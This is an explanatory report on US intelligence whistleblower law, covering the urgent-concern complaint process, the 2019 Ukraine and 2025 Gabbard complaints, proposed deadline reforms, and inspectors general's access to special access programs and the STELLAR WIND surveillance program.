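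The same law changed when the 14 days begin. They used to begin when the IG received the complaint, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, but now begin when the employee confirms the intention to report to Congress. The IG therefore does not have to rush a decision on a complaint the employee never meant for Congress. But employees who do not know that they must confirm may wait for a decision without realizing that the 14 days have not begun. The *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's website could mislead them because it gives the old rule.

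### Seven complaints in six months

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none of them to the Director of National Intelligence or Congress. It published short summaries of six.

| Allegation | Outcome | Reason given, or next step |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans unlawfully | Not an urgent concern | By the complainant's own account no collection took place; witnesses contradicted the complainant, and no records supported the claim |
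| Employees of an intelligence agency used their authority arbitrarily | Not an urgent concern | The complainant lacked firsthand knowledge of officials' intent and mostly speculated about their motives |
| An equal-employment office mishandled a complaint and disclosed protected information | Not an urgent concern | It was an individual employment grievance |
| A defense contractor used top-secret information in products that it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence" | No standing | The complainant's employer was outside the intelligence community; the ICIG referred the matter to the Pentagon's IG and two law enforcement agencies |
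| An intelligence officer wrongly refused to convene a panel on a reprisal claim | No standing | The ICIG's office reviewed how it runs such panels and moved the work to its lawyers |
| An employee abused authority and misused intelligence functions | Withdrawn | The complainant no longer intended to tell Congress; the office is still reviewing the allegations |
| Not published | Open | The ICIG had not finished with the complaint |

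Few people used this route. The ICIG's hotline received 318 complaints of all kinds in the same six months, up from 247 in the previous six months. Some of the seven complaints made through this route, such as the employment grievance, were a poor fit for it. A failed complaint can still produce results, as the contractor case did.

The figures are much weaker evidence of how much serious wrongdoing there was. They leave out complaints to other IGs, including those at the CIA and the Pentagon, and people who stayed silent because they feared for their careers. They also don't show whether the ICIG decided correctly. Outsiders have only a paragraph on each case, and the ICIG's decision is final within the executive branch.

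In two of the three cases that the ICIG judged not urgent, it mainly cited weak evidence. Fourteen days is a short time to gather evidence, especially because the office must often get records from the part of an agency that the complaint is about. In the case about arbitrary use of authority, more evidence arrived after the 14 days. The office said it might pursue the matter under its general powers, which set no deadline for telling Congress.

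How the ICIG classifies a rejected complaint also affects whether the complainant can go to the committees. In the office's flowchart, the process ends if the complaint falls outside the definition of an urgent concern. If the complaint meets the definition but does not appear credible, the complainant may still go to the committees under the DNI's directions. The office's statistics put all three rejected complaints in a single category, "Not Urgent; Does Not Appear Credible", and none of the summaries mentions directions for contacting Congress.

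DeVine read the law more generously, as letting employees inform the committees even when officials decide that a matter is not urgent. The wording allows both readings. It lets an employee go to the committees if the IG does not find a complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately. But the procedure is for complaints about an urgent concern, and since 2022 the IG alone decides what counts as urgent. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, told the House intelligence committee that DNIs had let even non-urgent complaints go to the committees. If that practice has ended, an IG can now keep a weak complaint from reaching Congress by classifying it as not urgent.

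The chair, vice chair or ranking minority member of either committee can ask for the findings of any ICIG investigation, and the DNI must supply them. This is only a partial check, because if the ICIG rejected a complaint without a full investigation, there may be no findings to request.

### Protection against reprisal

The 1998 Act had "protection" in its title but gave complainants no specific protection. It let employees report reprisals, which was of limited use to someone who had just lost a job. The 2010 law included a general ban on reprisals for complaints to the ICIG. In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred agencies from punishing employees for protected disclosures through personnel decisions or the loss of a security clearance. Congress wrote these protections into law in 2014 and extended them to disclosures to the intelligence committees.

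Contractors waited longer for specific statutory protection against reprisals, which they got only in January 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked NSA documents to the press in 2013, said that official channels offered no protection to someone in his position.

The protections cover more than urgent concerns. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows a violation of law, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public. The protections do not cover leaks to the press, and an agency can defend taking away an employee's clearance by showing that it would probably have done so without the disclosure. The ICIG must keep a complainant's name confidential unless disclosing it is unavoidable in an investigation or a Justice Department official needs it to decide whether to prosecute. That duty does not bind a journalist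 or member of Congress who learns the name.

An employee who suffers a reprisal first uses the agency's own review process, in which the agency's IG investigates and can recommend a remedy. If that fails, the employee can ask the ICIG for an external review panel of three IGs, normally chaired by the ICIG, which looks for clear error in the earlier decision. The ICIG decides whether to convene a panel, which has 180 days to finish. Under the 2012 directive, the agency head must consider the panel's recommendation but may reject it.

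The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received five new requests for panels in the six months to March 2026. It closed three and had 28 under evaluation at the end of the period. The one open panel was still waiting for its members.

The office also completed six reprisal investigations of its own in those months and partially substantiated one. In two of the unsubstantiated cases, CIA employees alleged reprisal for disclosures, including some made through the urgent-concern process. Judging by their case numbers, the office opened both in fiscal year 2023, so the employees had waited at least two years for an answer. An employee who reports an urgent concern can therefore expect a decision on the complaint within weeks but may wait years for a decision on any retaliation that follows.

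## What happened when an urgent complaint was held back?

Twice, urgent-concern complaints by employees about top government officials have stalled at the DNI's office. In 2019 an employee complained about President Trump, and the acting DNI relied on a legal opinion to keep the complaint from Congress. Congress received it about six weeks after the employee filed it. In 2025 an employee complained about the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, whose office did not issue the security directions that the employee needed. A few senior members of Congress saw a redacted version of the complaint after more than eight months.

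### The Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained to the ICIG about a July 25 phone call between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The employee alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to help his 2020 re-election campaign. The employee had learned about the call from White House officials and had not heard it. The complaint included a classified appendix and a letter to the chairs of the two intelligence committees.

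Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, used all 14 days the law allowed. On August 26 he wrote to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). Under the definition then in force, an urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the DNI's authority.

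Atkinson first addressed how serious the allegation was. Federal law bars anyone from soliciting a campaign contribution from a foreigner. He also thought a senior official who sought foreign help in an election would be vulnerable to any foreign intelligence service that knew about it. He then connected the matter to the DNI, who leads the agencies' work against foreign intelligence activities aimed at the United States. An executive order that Trump signed in September 2018 required the DNI to assess foreign interference after every US election. On July 19, 2019, six days before the call, then-DNI Dan Coats created a post to coordinate work on election threats.

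Atkinson decided that the complaint appeared credible because the employee knew the subject and had authorized access to the information, and because his own office had found other information that supported the account. He disclosed that his staff had seen some signs of "arguable political bias" by the employee in favor of a rival candidate, but they did not change his mind. He reached his conclusion without asking for the White House's records of the call, because he had only 14 days and expected long negotiations over them. He asked the White House counsel for the records, and sent a notice to preserve them, on the same day that he wrote to Maguire.

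Maguire had until September 2 to send the complaint to the committees. His office asked OLC whether he had to.

### OLC's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern and that Maguire did not have to forward it. Steven Engel, who headed the office, issued the classified opinion on September 3, the day after the deadline. An unclassified version followed on September 24.

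Engel's argument depended on the words "intelligence activity", which he took to mean the work of the intelligence agencies themselves, such as gathering intelligence and running operations. A 1981 executive order defines the term this way, and other parts of the National Security Act use it similarly. The president is not a member of the intelligence community, and a diplomatic call is not an intelligence operation.

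Engel found support in the limits on IGs' powers. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Transportation Department's IG had no authority to join one of the department's routine investigations. An IG could check how well the department enforced its rules but could not do the enforcing. By the same logic, Engel argued, the ICIG could examine how the DNI handled election interference but could not investigate the interference itself. The ICIG's job, he wrote, was "to watch the watchers". He accepted that an outsider's conduct could sometimes qualify, for example if the outsider conspired with an intelligence officer or defrauded an intelligence agency.

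According to Engel, a credible allegation of a crime outside the intelligence agencies should go to the Justice Department, and this complaint had already gone to its Criminal Division. That left a complaint against the president with a department whose head he could fire.

### How Congress found out

Maguire kept the contents of the complaint from Congress, but Atkinson made sure the committees knew it existed. On September 9 he wrote to the leaders of the House intelligence committee that he had found an urgent and credible concern and that Maguire had not forwarded it, but he did not reveal what the concern was about (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). He believed Maguire was acting in good faith but thought the refusal broke with past practice.

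The next day Schiff (2019), the committee's Democratic chair, wrote to Maguire to demand the complaint. Jason Klitenic, general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019), replied on September 13. He said the complaint was about someone outside the intelligence community and involved "confidential and potentially privileged communications". He argued that the DNI could not release these on his own authority, and that this made the complaint different from those that earlier DNIs had forwarded. Klitenic also rejected Schiff's view that the employee could go to the committees directly, arguing that this right, too, existed only if the complaint was an urgent concern.

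OLC had based its opinion on the wording of the statute, but Klitenic also made a constitutional argument. He cited President Clinton's statement on signing the 1998 whistleblower law, in which Clinton claimed a presidential power to review and control the disclosure of some classified information. He also quoted a 2010 letter in which the Obama administration warned that giving intelligence employees "unilateral discretion" to disclose secrets to Congress would be unconstitutional. Presidents of both parties had taken this position, although no court had ruled on it in a case like this one.

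On September 17 Atkinson told the committee that he and Maguire had reached an "impasse" (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). He was using one of the five grounds on which an ICIG may report to the committees directly, an unresolved disagreement with the DNI. He disagreed with the decision Maguire had reached with the Justice Department but accepted that it bound him. He had asked to tell the committees at least the general subject of the complaint but had not received permission. He also worried about the employee, who had Maguire's personal promise of protection from reprisal but might not have a legal right to that protection.

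A week later, the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, formally notified Maguire that his client intended to contact the committees, according to a letter to Bakaj from Schiff (2019). By then the dispute was public, and on September 25 the administration released a redacted version of the complaint.

The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) later described this as the result of normal negotiation between the branches. Engel pointed out that Maguire, in consultation with OLC, had supported Atkinson's notice to the committees, which had led to the release. The notice clearly mattered, since a committee can't ask for a complaint it doesn't know about. But the president chose to release the complaint, and under OLC's reading he could lawfully have withheld it.

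### Which reading fits the law's words?

On October 22, 2019, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) sent OLC a joint letter asking it to withdraw or change the opinion. Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019) reported that more than 60 IGs signed it, including those of the intelligence agencies. According to Euronews (2019), they wrote that OLC had "substituted its judgment" for the ICIG's and had left employees across the government unsure which disclosures the law protected. Engel replied three days later that the opinion did not affect any law against reprisals. The IGs and OLC disagreed about what counts as an urgent concern and who decides.

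OLC had the better argument about what counts as an urgent concern. Atkinson showed that the DNI was responsible for countering foreign interference in elections. But the law required a problem with the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and he did not explain which activity the president's call had affected. On his reading, almost any misconduct that a foreign power could exploit might qualify. He came closest to an explanation in a footnote about the complaint's claim that Trump had suspended security assistance to Ukraine. If the motive was improper, he wrote, the suspension "might" involve the DNI's responsibility for the intelligence budget.

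CIGIE suggested a stronger basis, the employee's additional allegation that White House lawyers had put the transcript of the call on a separate computer system reserved for some of the most sensitive intelligence. Misusing an intelligence system is much closer to the "operation of an intelligence activity" than a diplomatic call is. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) replied that Atkinson had not relied on this allegation, that nobody had identified a rule the lawyers broke, and that Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of transcripts was outside his authority. The first point explains why OLC's opinion did not discuss the allegation, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the allegation from Congress, because Atkinson had sent Maguire the whole complaint.

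The IGs had the better argument about who decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern. Under the law, the DNI "shall" forward a credible complaint once the ICIG has sent it on. Engel replied that the law gave the ICIG the last word only on credibility. Since it did not name anyone to decide whether a complaint met the definition of an urgent concern, he reasoned, each official had to check before acting. Engel was right that the law named no one, but it let a DNI who disagreed with the ICIG send comments along with the complaint. Maguire could have forwarded the complaint with OLC's opinion attached and let the committees judge. Engel's reading gave the DNI a power to withhold complaints much like the one Congress had left out of the 1998 Act.

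In a footnote to his August letter, Atkinson wrote that the DNI would have had to forward the complaint even if the ICIG had found it neither urgent nor credible.

The 2022 changes to the law settled only who decides whether a complaint qualifies as urgent. An ICIG could still reject a complaint like the Ukraine one for the reason OLC gave, that it did not relate to an intelligence activity. But if the ICIG accepted it, the DNI could no longer lawfully overrule that decision.

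House Republicans McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) objected in a letter to Atkinson that the complaint relied on press reports, speculation and other people's accounts. In April 2026 Gabbard and the House intelligence committee released transcripts of Atkinson's testimony. According to the Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026), the transcripts showed that the employee had been in contact with congressional Democrats before filing and had not disclosed this on the complaint form. That is a fair reason to examine the employee's motives and check the claims carefully. But the legal test was only whether the information appeared credible, and Atkinson had found support for it elsewhere.

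### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The second complaint concerned an intelligence report based on a call the NSA had intercepted between two foreign nationals. They had discussed a person close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. A senior intelligence official told CBS that analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation.

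The employee alleged that someone had restricted the report's distribution for political purposes. Bakaj, who also represents this employee, said his client alleged that Gabbard had taken a paper copy to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and had told the NSA to send the classified details only to Gabbard. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

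Most of the dates below come from a letter that Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit representing the employee, sent to Gabbard's general counsel on February 11, 2026. That letter quotes one that Christopher Fox, the current ICIG, sent to the intelligence committees nine days earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint with the ICIG, leaving out compartmented details |
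| May 9 | Gabbard places an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office |
| May 21 | The employee completes the complaint, adding compartmented evidence that the ICIG's investigators had asked for |
| June 4 | Tamara Johnson, the acting ICIG, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot determine whether they appear credible |
| June 6 | The ICIG's office tells the employee, who gives notice of wanting to contact the committees; the office asks Gabbard's lawyers for security directions |
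| June 9 | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds that the first allegation does not appear credible and still cannot assess the second |
| June onward | The ICIG's office repeats its request at least monthly |
| Fall 2025 | The Senate confirms Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, as ICIG |
| November 21 | The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard asking for directions, with copies to both committees |
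| Early December | Fox discusses the complaint in person with Gabbard and her top lawyer |
| Early February 2026 | After *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the complaint exists, Fox shows a redacted version to senior lawmakers |

Johnson reached the first decision 14 days after the employee completed the complaint. Because Johnson had not found the complaint credible, Gabbard did not have to forward it. The employee needed Gabbard's security directions to contact the committees, and the complaint stalled at this step.

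### Four accounts of the delay

Gabbard denied mishandling the complaint. In a social media post on February 7, 2026, she wrote that she had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she had to review it to advise on sharing it securely. Her general counsel, Jack Dever, wrote to the employee's lawyers the same day. He said that the law set no deadline for security directions, and that the employee had made the problem worse by putting highly classified intelligence in the complaint form. He argued that showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress. The members had to hand it back after reading it and could not take notes. Dever also argued that the employee could tell Congress that the complaint existed but not what was in it.

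Fox blamed the delay on the difficulty of handling such sensitive material, the 43-day government shutdown that began in October 2025, and the wait for the Senate to confirm officials in the DNI's office. He called the underlying report the most sensitive that his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. The agency that produced it would normally brief only the Gang of Eight on such material, and only orally. Fox did not consider the complaint an urgent concern, and noted that Johnson's office had "administratively closed" it in June without investigating further. But he left her decision in place, and wrote that her second finding had "no legal effect" on the employee's right to go to the committees.

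The lawyers at Whistleblower Aid accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. They conceded that Dever might be "technically correct" that the law set no deadline, but argued that no reasonable person would read it as allowing an indefinite wait. They also disputed his account of the form, saying their client had kept compartmented information out of it and supplied that material later, at the investigators' request. The lawyers wanted their client to brief the committees in person, and threatened to sue if directions did not arrive by February 13.

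Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told CBS News that the first IG had issued a "ruling of urgency" and that the new one later contradicted it. He was troubled that the complaint had "sat out there" for so many months. He had read it, but so much was blacked out that he could not judge whether it was credible. The Republican chairs of the two committees, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, also read a redacted version and agreed with the finding that it was not credible.

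Warner and the chairs each described only part of what Johnson decided. She found that the allegations, if true, would meet the definition of an urgent concern. She also found one allegation not credible, but never reached a view on the second, about the possible crime. Fox's point about the closed file is weak evidence either way, since an office can close a serious complaint without examining it properly.

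Even if Gabbard first saw the complaint in late January, as she claimed, it is hard to conclude that she acted promptly. By then the ICIG's office had been asking her lawyers for directions for more than seven months, and she had known about the complaint since at least December, when she discussed it with Fox. The sensitivity of the intelligence explains why her office might have needed weeks to arrange a secure meeting, but not why it still had not given the employee any directions by February 11, when senior lawmakers had already read the complaint in secure conditions.

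If the lawyers' account is right, the ICIG's office also missed a deadline. It had three days to tell the employee about Johnson's second finding. The lawyers wrote that they and their client first learned of it from Fox's letter, almost eight months after Johnson made the finding.

### The adviser and the former aide

Kirk's placement in the ICIG's office drew attention before the complaint became public. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2025 that he worked inside the office but answered to Gabbard. Stephen Lynch, a House Democrat, wrote to Johnson that this raised "troubling questions" about the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, responded that Kirk was there as part of the transition team and had found evidence of "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by the ICIG's staff.

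Kirk arrived after the employee's first filing but before the complaint was completed. Neither the lawyers' letter nor the CBS report shows that he saw the complaint or influenced Johnson's decisions. The arrangement was still risky, because employees are less likely to bring a complaint about the DNI to an office where one of the DNI's advisers works, even if that adviser never reads the complaints.

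The U.S. Code's criteria for choosing an ICIG do not exclude someone who has just worked for the DNI, as Fox had. His handling of the complaint does not settle whether he was independent of Gabbard. He took it to senior lawmakers, upheld his predecessor's decision and confirmed the employee's right to go to the committees, none of which helped Gabbard. But he also told Congress that he did not think the complaint was urgent, and lawmakers had to weigh that opinion knowing that he had recently worked for the person accused.

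### Refusal and silence

In both cases, the complaint had to pass through the accused or someone who answered to the accused. In 2019, Maguire was not personally implicated, but he and the OLC lawyers who advised him worked for the president. In 2025, the employee needed directions from the official whose conduct was in question.

The way each complaint was held back affected what others could do about it. Maguire refused openly and gave a reason, so Atkinson could dispute it, other IGs could support him, and Congress could later change the wording OLC had relied on. Gabbard's office did not formally refuse anything but left requests unanswered, so the employee had no decision to challenge. A lawsuit would also have been difficult because, as DeVine noted, the law bars courts from reviewing actions taken under the procedure. The employee's lawyers could argue that failing to act is not an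 "action", but a judge might not agree.

The ICIG's office also responded differently. Atkinson told the committees about the problem within a week of Maguire's missed deadline. Johnson could have reported an unresolved disagreement with Gabbard in the same way once the first requests went unanswered. The lawyers' chronology lists the office's repeated requests for directions but no such report before Fox's letter of February 2026. Johnson may have thought that a slow reply was not yet a disagreement. As an acting official, she may also have been reluctant to confront the DNI, especially since Trump had dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

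### A seven-day limit

In May 2026 the Senate intelligence committee proposed a deadline for security directions. Section 306 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026, S. 4615) would keep the requirement for directions but let a complainant go to the committees without them if the director gave none within seven calendar days of the complainant's notice. The same exception would apply to complaints made through the CIA's IG.

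If this had been the law in 2025, the employee who gave notice on June 6 could have gone to the committees after June 13. Cotton, who had dismissed the complaint about Gabbard as another effort by the president's critics, reported the bill to the full Senate on May 20, 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar that day. It would still need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature to become law.

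The proposal has gaps. It would amend the laws for the ICIG and the CIA's IG but not the separate law for the other intelligence IGs. An NSA employee who complained through the Pentagon's IG would still have no deadline, although the same employee could go to the ICIG instead. A director could also meet the deadline with directions that were hard to follow, such as allowing a meeting only with the Gang of Eight. And the section does not explain how an employee without directions should carry compartmented evidence to Congress. An employee who got this wrong could be accused of mishandling secrets, so a cautious one might wait anyway.

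The exception would also reopen the constitutional dispute. If the director did not respond within seven days, an employee could take classified information to Congress without anyone's approval, which is close to what the Obama administration called unconstitutional in 2010. The bill's supporters could reply that the director had a week to set conditions and chose not to. That opportunity makes the exception easier to defend than the 1998 Senate bill, which gave the executive branch no chance to set conditions.

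Gabbard left office in June 2026 (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*). Unless Congress enacts a deadline, any later DNI could keep a complainant waiting in the same way.

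## Can inspectors general see the most secret programs?

The complaints of 2019 and 2025 stalled after an inspector general (IG) had examined them. A secret program can also remain unknown to an IG, who then has nothing to report. IGs formally have access to almost everything their agencies do, but they depend on other people, often those who work for the program, to tell them it exists, admit their staff and hand over the records.

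### The legal right

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave each IG access to "all records" and other material that were available to the agency and related to its programs. In 2010 the FBI's lawyers began holding back some records from the Justice Department's IG, including grand jury testimony, wiretap material and consumer credit information, because other laws restricted who could see them.

In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) largely accepted the FBI's argument. It concluded that the general wording of the 1978 Act did not override specific secrecy laws, because Congress had not clearly said that it should. The department could still give its IG the material for most purposes, such as reviewing how agents had run a criminal investigation, but not for work with little connection to law enforcement, such as a routine financial audit.

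The argument was reasonable, because courts often require a clear statement before they let a general law override a specific one. But it meant that an agency under review could decide whether the IG's reasons for wanting a record were good enough. Michael Horowitz, then the department's IG, and members of both parties in Congress objected strongly.

Congress supplied the clear statement in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016. An IG now has a right of timely access to the agency's records despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions the IG and limits the IG's access. Grand jury material has a separate procedure, under which the attorney general can deny requests from most IGs.

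The 2016 Act's exception for laws that mention the IG preserved the provisions that let the defense and energy secretaries keep certain secrets from their IGs. The Act therefore helped least where an IG is most likely to be refused access.

The 2010 law gives the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) a separate right of "direct access" to records in any compartment, though an agency could still try to refuse for another reason. If an employee or contractor will not cooperate, the law requires the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), not the ICIG, to take action, which can include dismissing the employee or ending the contract.

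None of these laws gives an IG a quick way to force a reluctant agency to comply. In May 2025 the head of the Education Department's IG office wrote to House committees about six weeks of "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" during a review of staffing changes, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. An agency that can also cite national security has more reasons to delay than an ordinary civilian department like Education.

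### Special access programs

A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level normally requires. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, only a few officials can create one, including the defense secretary, the energy secretary and the DNI. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual protections would not be enough.

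Even people with a top-secret clearance need separate approval to get access to a special access program (SAP). At the Pentagon, a sponsor nominates the person and explains why he or she needs to know about the program. An official who controls access then approves or rejects the request. Anyone approved gets a briefing and signs a secrecy agreement, which officials call being "read in". The procedure suits engineers and analysts who will contribute to the program's work. Auditors don't contribute to that work, so they get access only if the official accepts oversight as a reason to know.

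SAPs also differ in how much the government admits about them and how much it tells Congress. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the reporting rules for the Pentagon's programs.

| Type | What the government admits | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The program exists, but its details are classified | A yearly report to the defense committees, with a description and costs |
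| Unacknowledged | Nothing, to anyone outside the program who has no need to know | The same yearly report |
| Waived | Nothing, as with other unacknowledged programs | The defense secretary may leave information out of the report and give it only to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee |

The F-117 stealth fighter, for example, first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not admit that it existed until November 1988.

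Before starting a new SAP, the defense secretary must notify the armed services committees and the appropriators who handle defense spending, then wait 30 days. Urgent-concern complaints go to the intelligence committees instead. Other laws require reports to those committees on intelligence activities, but an employee who complains about a waived weapons program could still be complaining to legislators who have never heard of it. The few members who know about the program may sit on other committees and never see the complaint.

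The Pentagon's IG needs no separate law to examine special access programs (SAPs) because the general right of access covers them. The department's directive on SAPs requires the IG to keep a dedicated staff trained to audit and investigate these programs. Those staff must still be read into each program. If a program's managers object, the defense secretary can block access but must notify Congress.

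That arrangement is reasonable for a program the IG already knows about, but it helps less with one the IG has never heard of. The obvious place to ask about unknown programs is the Pentagon's central office for SAPs, which also deals with Congress about them. An IG and a committee may therefore both be relying on the same office for a complete and honest account.

### Compartments and nuclear secrets

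Compartmented intelligence works in much the same way, but mainly protects the sources and methods of spying. Intercepted communications and human sources, for example, have separate compartments, with smaller ones inside them. An investigator who follows a case through several agencies may need to request a new briefing at each step. The people who control the compartment also learn from each request what the investigator is interested in.

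The Energy Department also holds information about the design of nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. The IG's auditors need the department's own clearances to read it, and further approval for some categories of weapons data. With these, they audit the weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary uses the power to bar them. Oversight is easier here than with an unacknowledged SAP because the laboratories' existence and purpose are public knowledge.

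### A surveillance program with no inspector general

The best-documented case of an IG being kept out is the warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized on October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. Under the cover name STELLAR WIND, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted international calls and emails, including those of Americans, without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. It also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. Bush renewed the authorization every 30 to 60 days until early 2007, by which time the program had been brought under court orders in stages.

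In 2008 Congress ordered the IGs of the agencies involved to review the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. The classified report by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), released with redactions in 2015, describes how people gained access to the program. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, could give access to the agency's operational staff, and later let the program's manager do so. He needed the White House's approval to give access to members of Congress, judges of the surveillance court or the NSA's own IG.

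The NSA's general counsel was read in on the first day, but the IG was not read in until August 2002, ten months later. The general counsel told the reviewers that the president would not allow the IG to be read in earlier. Hayden did not remember why the IG had been left out, but thought it would have been inappropriate to include him before operations had settled and anyone knew how long the program would last. By the summer of 2002 Hayden wanted regular oversight, and he recalled having to "make a case" for it to the White House.

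In a draft quoted in emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, the NSA's IG office conceded that reviewers could not determine the exact reasons for the delay. One suggestion was that Bush was waiting for a permanent IG to replace the acting one. As emptywheel pointed out, that does not explain the last four months, because Joel Brenner became the permanent IG in April.

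The other IGs had little part in the program's early oversight:

- The DNI's office did not exist until 2005. Its IG found that the office's oversight staff had not received timely access to the program.
- In December 2005, after *The New York Times* exposed the program, 39 members of Congress asked the Pentagon's IG to review it. He passed their letter to the NSA's IG in January. The DoD Inspector General (2009) later found that only six officials in the defense secretary's own office had access.
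- Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's IG, announced a review of that department's role in November 2006, more than five years after the program began.
- The CIA's IG reported on the CIA's part in 2009, as the 2008 law required.

### What the delay cost

For the first ten months, one of the NSA's own lawyers did most of the oversight. The agency had few written rules for the program, and secrecy made this worse. The IG's office investigated what it believed were the first two violations of the president's order. It found that both were unintentional and blamed them partly on staff having to carry out an order that few, if any, of them had been able to read. In December 2002 the IG advised Hayden to give written instructions to the people running the program. Hayden issued the first instructions in March 2003, 17 months after the program began.

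Brenner, in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*, gave a more practical reason for getting involved early. IGs usually audit a program only after it has run for some years, which keeps them out of decisions they will later have to judge. Brenner feared that if he waited, the NSA would not have kept the records an audit needed. He and his deputy instead asked for written procedures from the start, partly because asking was the best way to get someone to write them.

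Even after Brenner was read in, his access was limited. Hayden let him read the president's authorizations but told him not to copy them. Brenner copied them anyway and kept them in a safe, because he would not take responsibility for overseeing a program without a record of its terms. The program's manager then delayed his requests for data. He got better cooperation only after going to the program's offices and asking the staff which of them wanted to testify when the public found out. This is Brenner's own account, written almost two decades later, and it shows him in a good light. But the delays he described closely resemble those the ICIG complained of in 2026.

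The IG's office eventually carried out three investigations and ten reviews, according to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. In 2004 it found that the NSA still had no clear written procedures for collecting and sharing the material. In 2005 it found that the system for adding and removing surveillance targets relied on email and was unreliable. Staff had left some phone numbers and internet addresses under surveillance for too long, and had added others because of typing errors. In 2004 the NSA had deleted the records for one incident, so nobody could work out how much it had collected.

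The IG might have caught some of these problems sooner with an earlier start, though several persisted for years after the IG was admitted. The delay does not seem to have hidden widespread abuse by the NSA's staff. The IG found no intentional misuse, and a 2006 review of a random sample concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of the domestic targets had a link to al-Qaeda, its associates or international terrorist threats.

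The NSA's IG, Brenner, could check whether the agency obeyed the president's order, but he could not properly examine the more serious question of whether the order was lawful. A single OLC lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinion supporting the program. In December 2003 Brenner asked the vice president's counsel for access to the program's legal opinions, was told that the request should come from Hayden, and then asked Hayden to seek permission. Brenner wrote that neither he nor the NSA's general counsel was allowed to see Yoo's opinion.

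That reasoning was weak because, as Yoo's successors at the Justice Department noticed, it ignored a provision of the surveillance law that covered wartime. Their objections led to a confrontation with the White House in March 2004 in which several senior officials nearly resigned. If more people had read Yoo's reasoning in 2001, they might have found the mistake much earlier. Even Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general at the time, was never given access to the program, although the attorney general asked the White House to admit him.

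Congress heard about the program mainly from the people running it. The NSA gave 49 briefings to members and staff between October 2001 and January 2007, most of them after the newspaper story. The Senate intelligence committee first received some of the IG's reports on May 31, 2006, almost four years after he was admitted to the program. The House committee got them in January 2008. The White House asked for redactions in several of the reports. Agencies were supposed to report unlawful activities to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, but its members were not cleared for the program, so the NSA reported violations to Bush through his counsel.

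The law is stronger now than in 2001, when the NSA's director appointed the agency's IG. Congress brought the office under the 1978 Act in 2010, so a current IG who learned of such a program would have a statutory duty to keep Congress informed. But that duty applies only if the IG learns of the program, and a president who wanted to repeat the 2001 arrangement would keep it from the IG.

### "Direct access" in 2026

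In its semiannual report for the six months to March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community had to certify whether it had received full and direct access to information. It reported "substantive delays" in getting information from intelligence agencies and their inspectors general, and put the details in the classified version.

The ICIG explained that it has no technical means of its own to reach most records outside the DNI's office. If it wants emails or access logs from the CIA, for example, someone at the CIA normally has to find and send them. The unit that does this may be close to the people under review, or even led by one of them. It could hide records, warn the person concerned, or give the request low priority, and the ICIG might have trouble telling which had happened.

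In *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) described to the House intelligence committee in June, as an example, a dispute between the DNI's office and an agency he did not name. In October 2025, a private citizen brought the DNI's office allegations of crime by someone who turned out to work for that agency. The DNI's staff shared a draft memo about the allegations with the agency's leaders, and the memo's contents later leaked to the press. The agency's security office then investigated only the DNI's staff who had handled the allegations.

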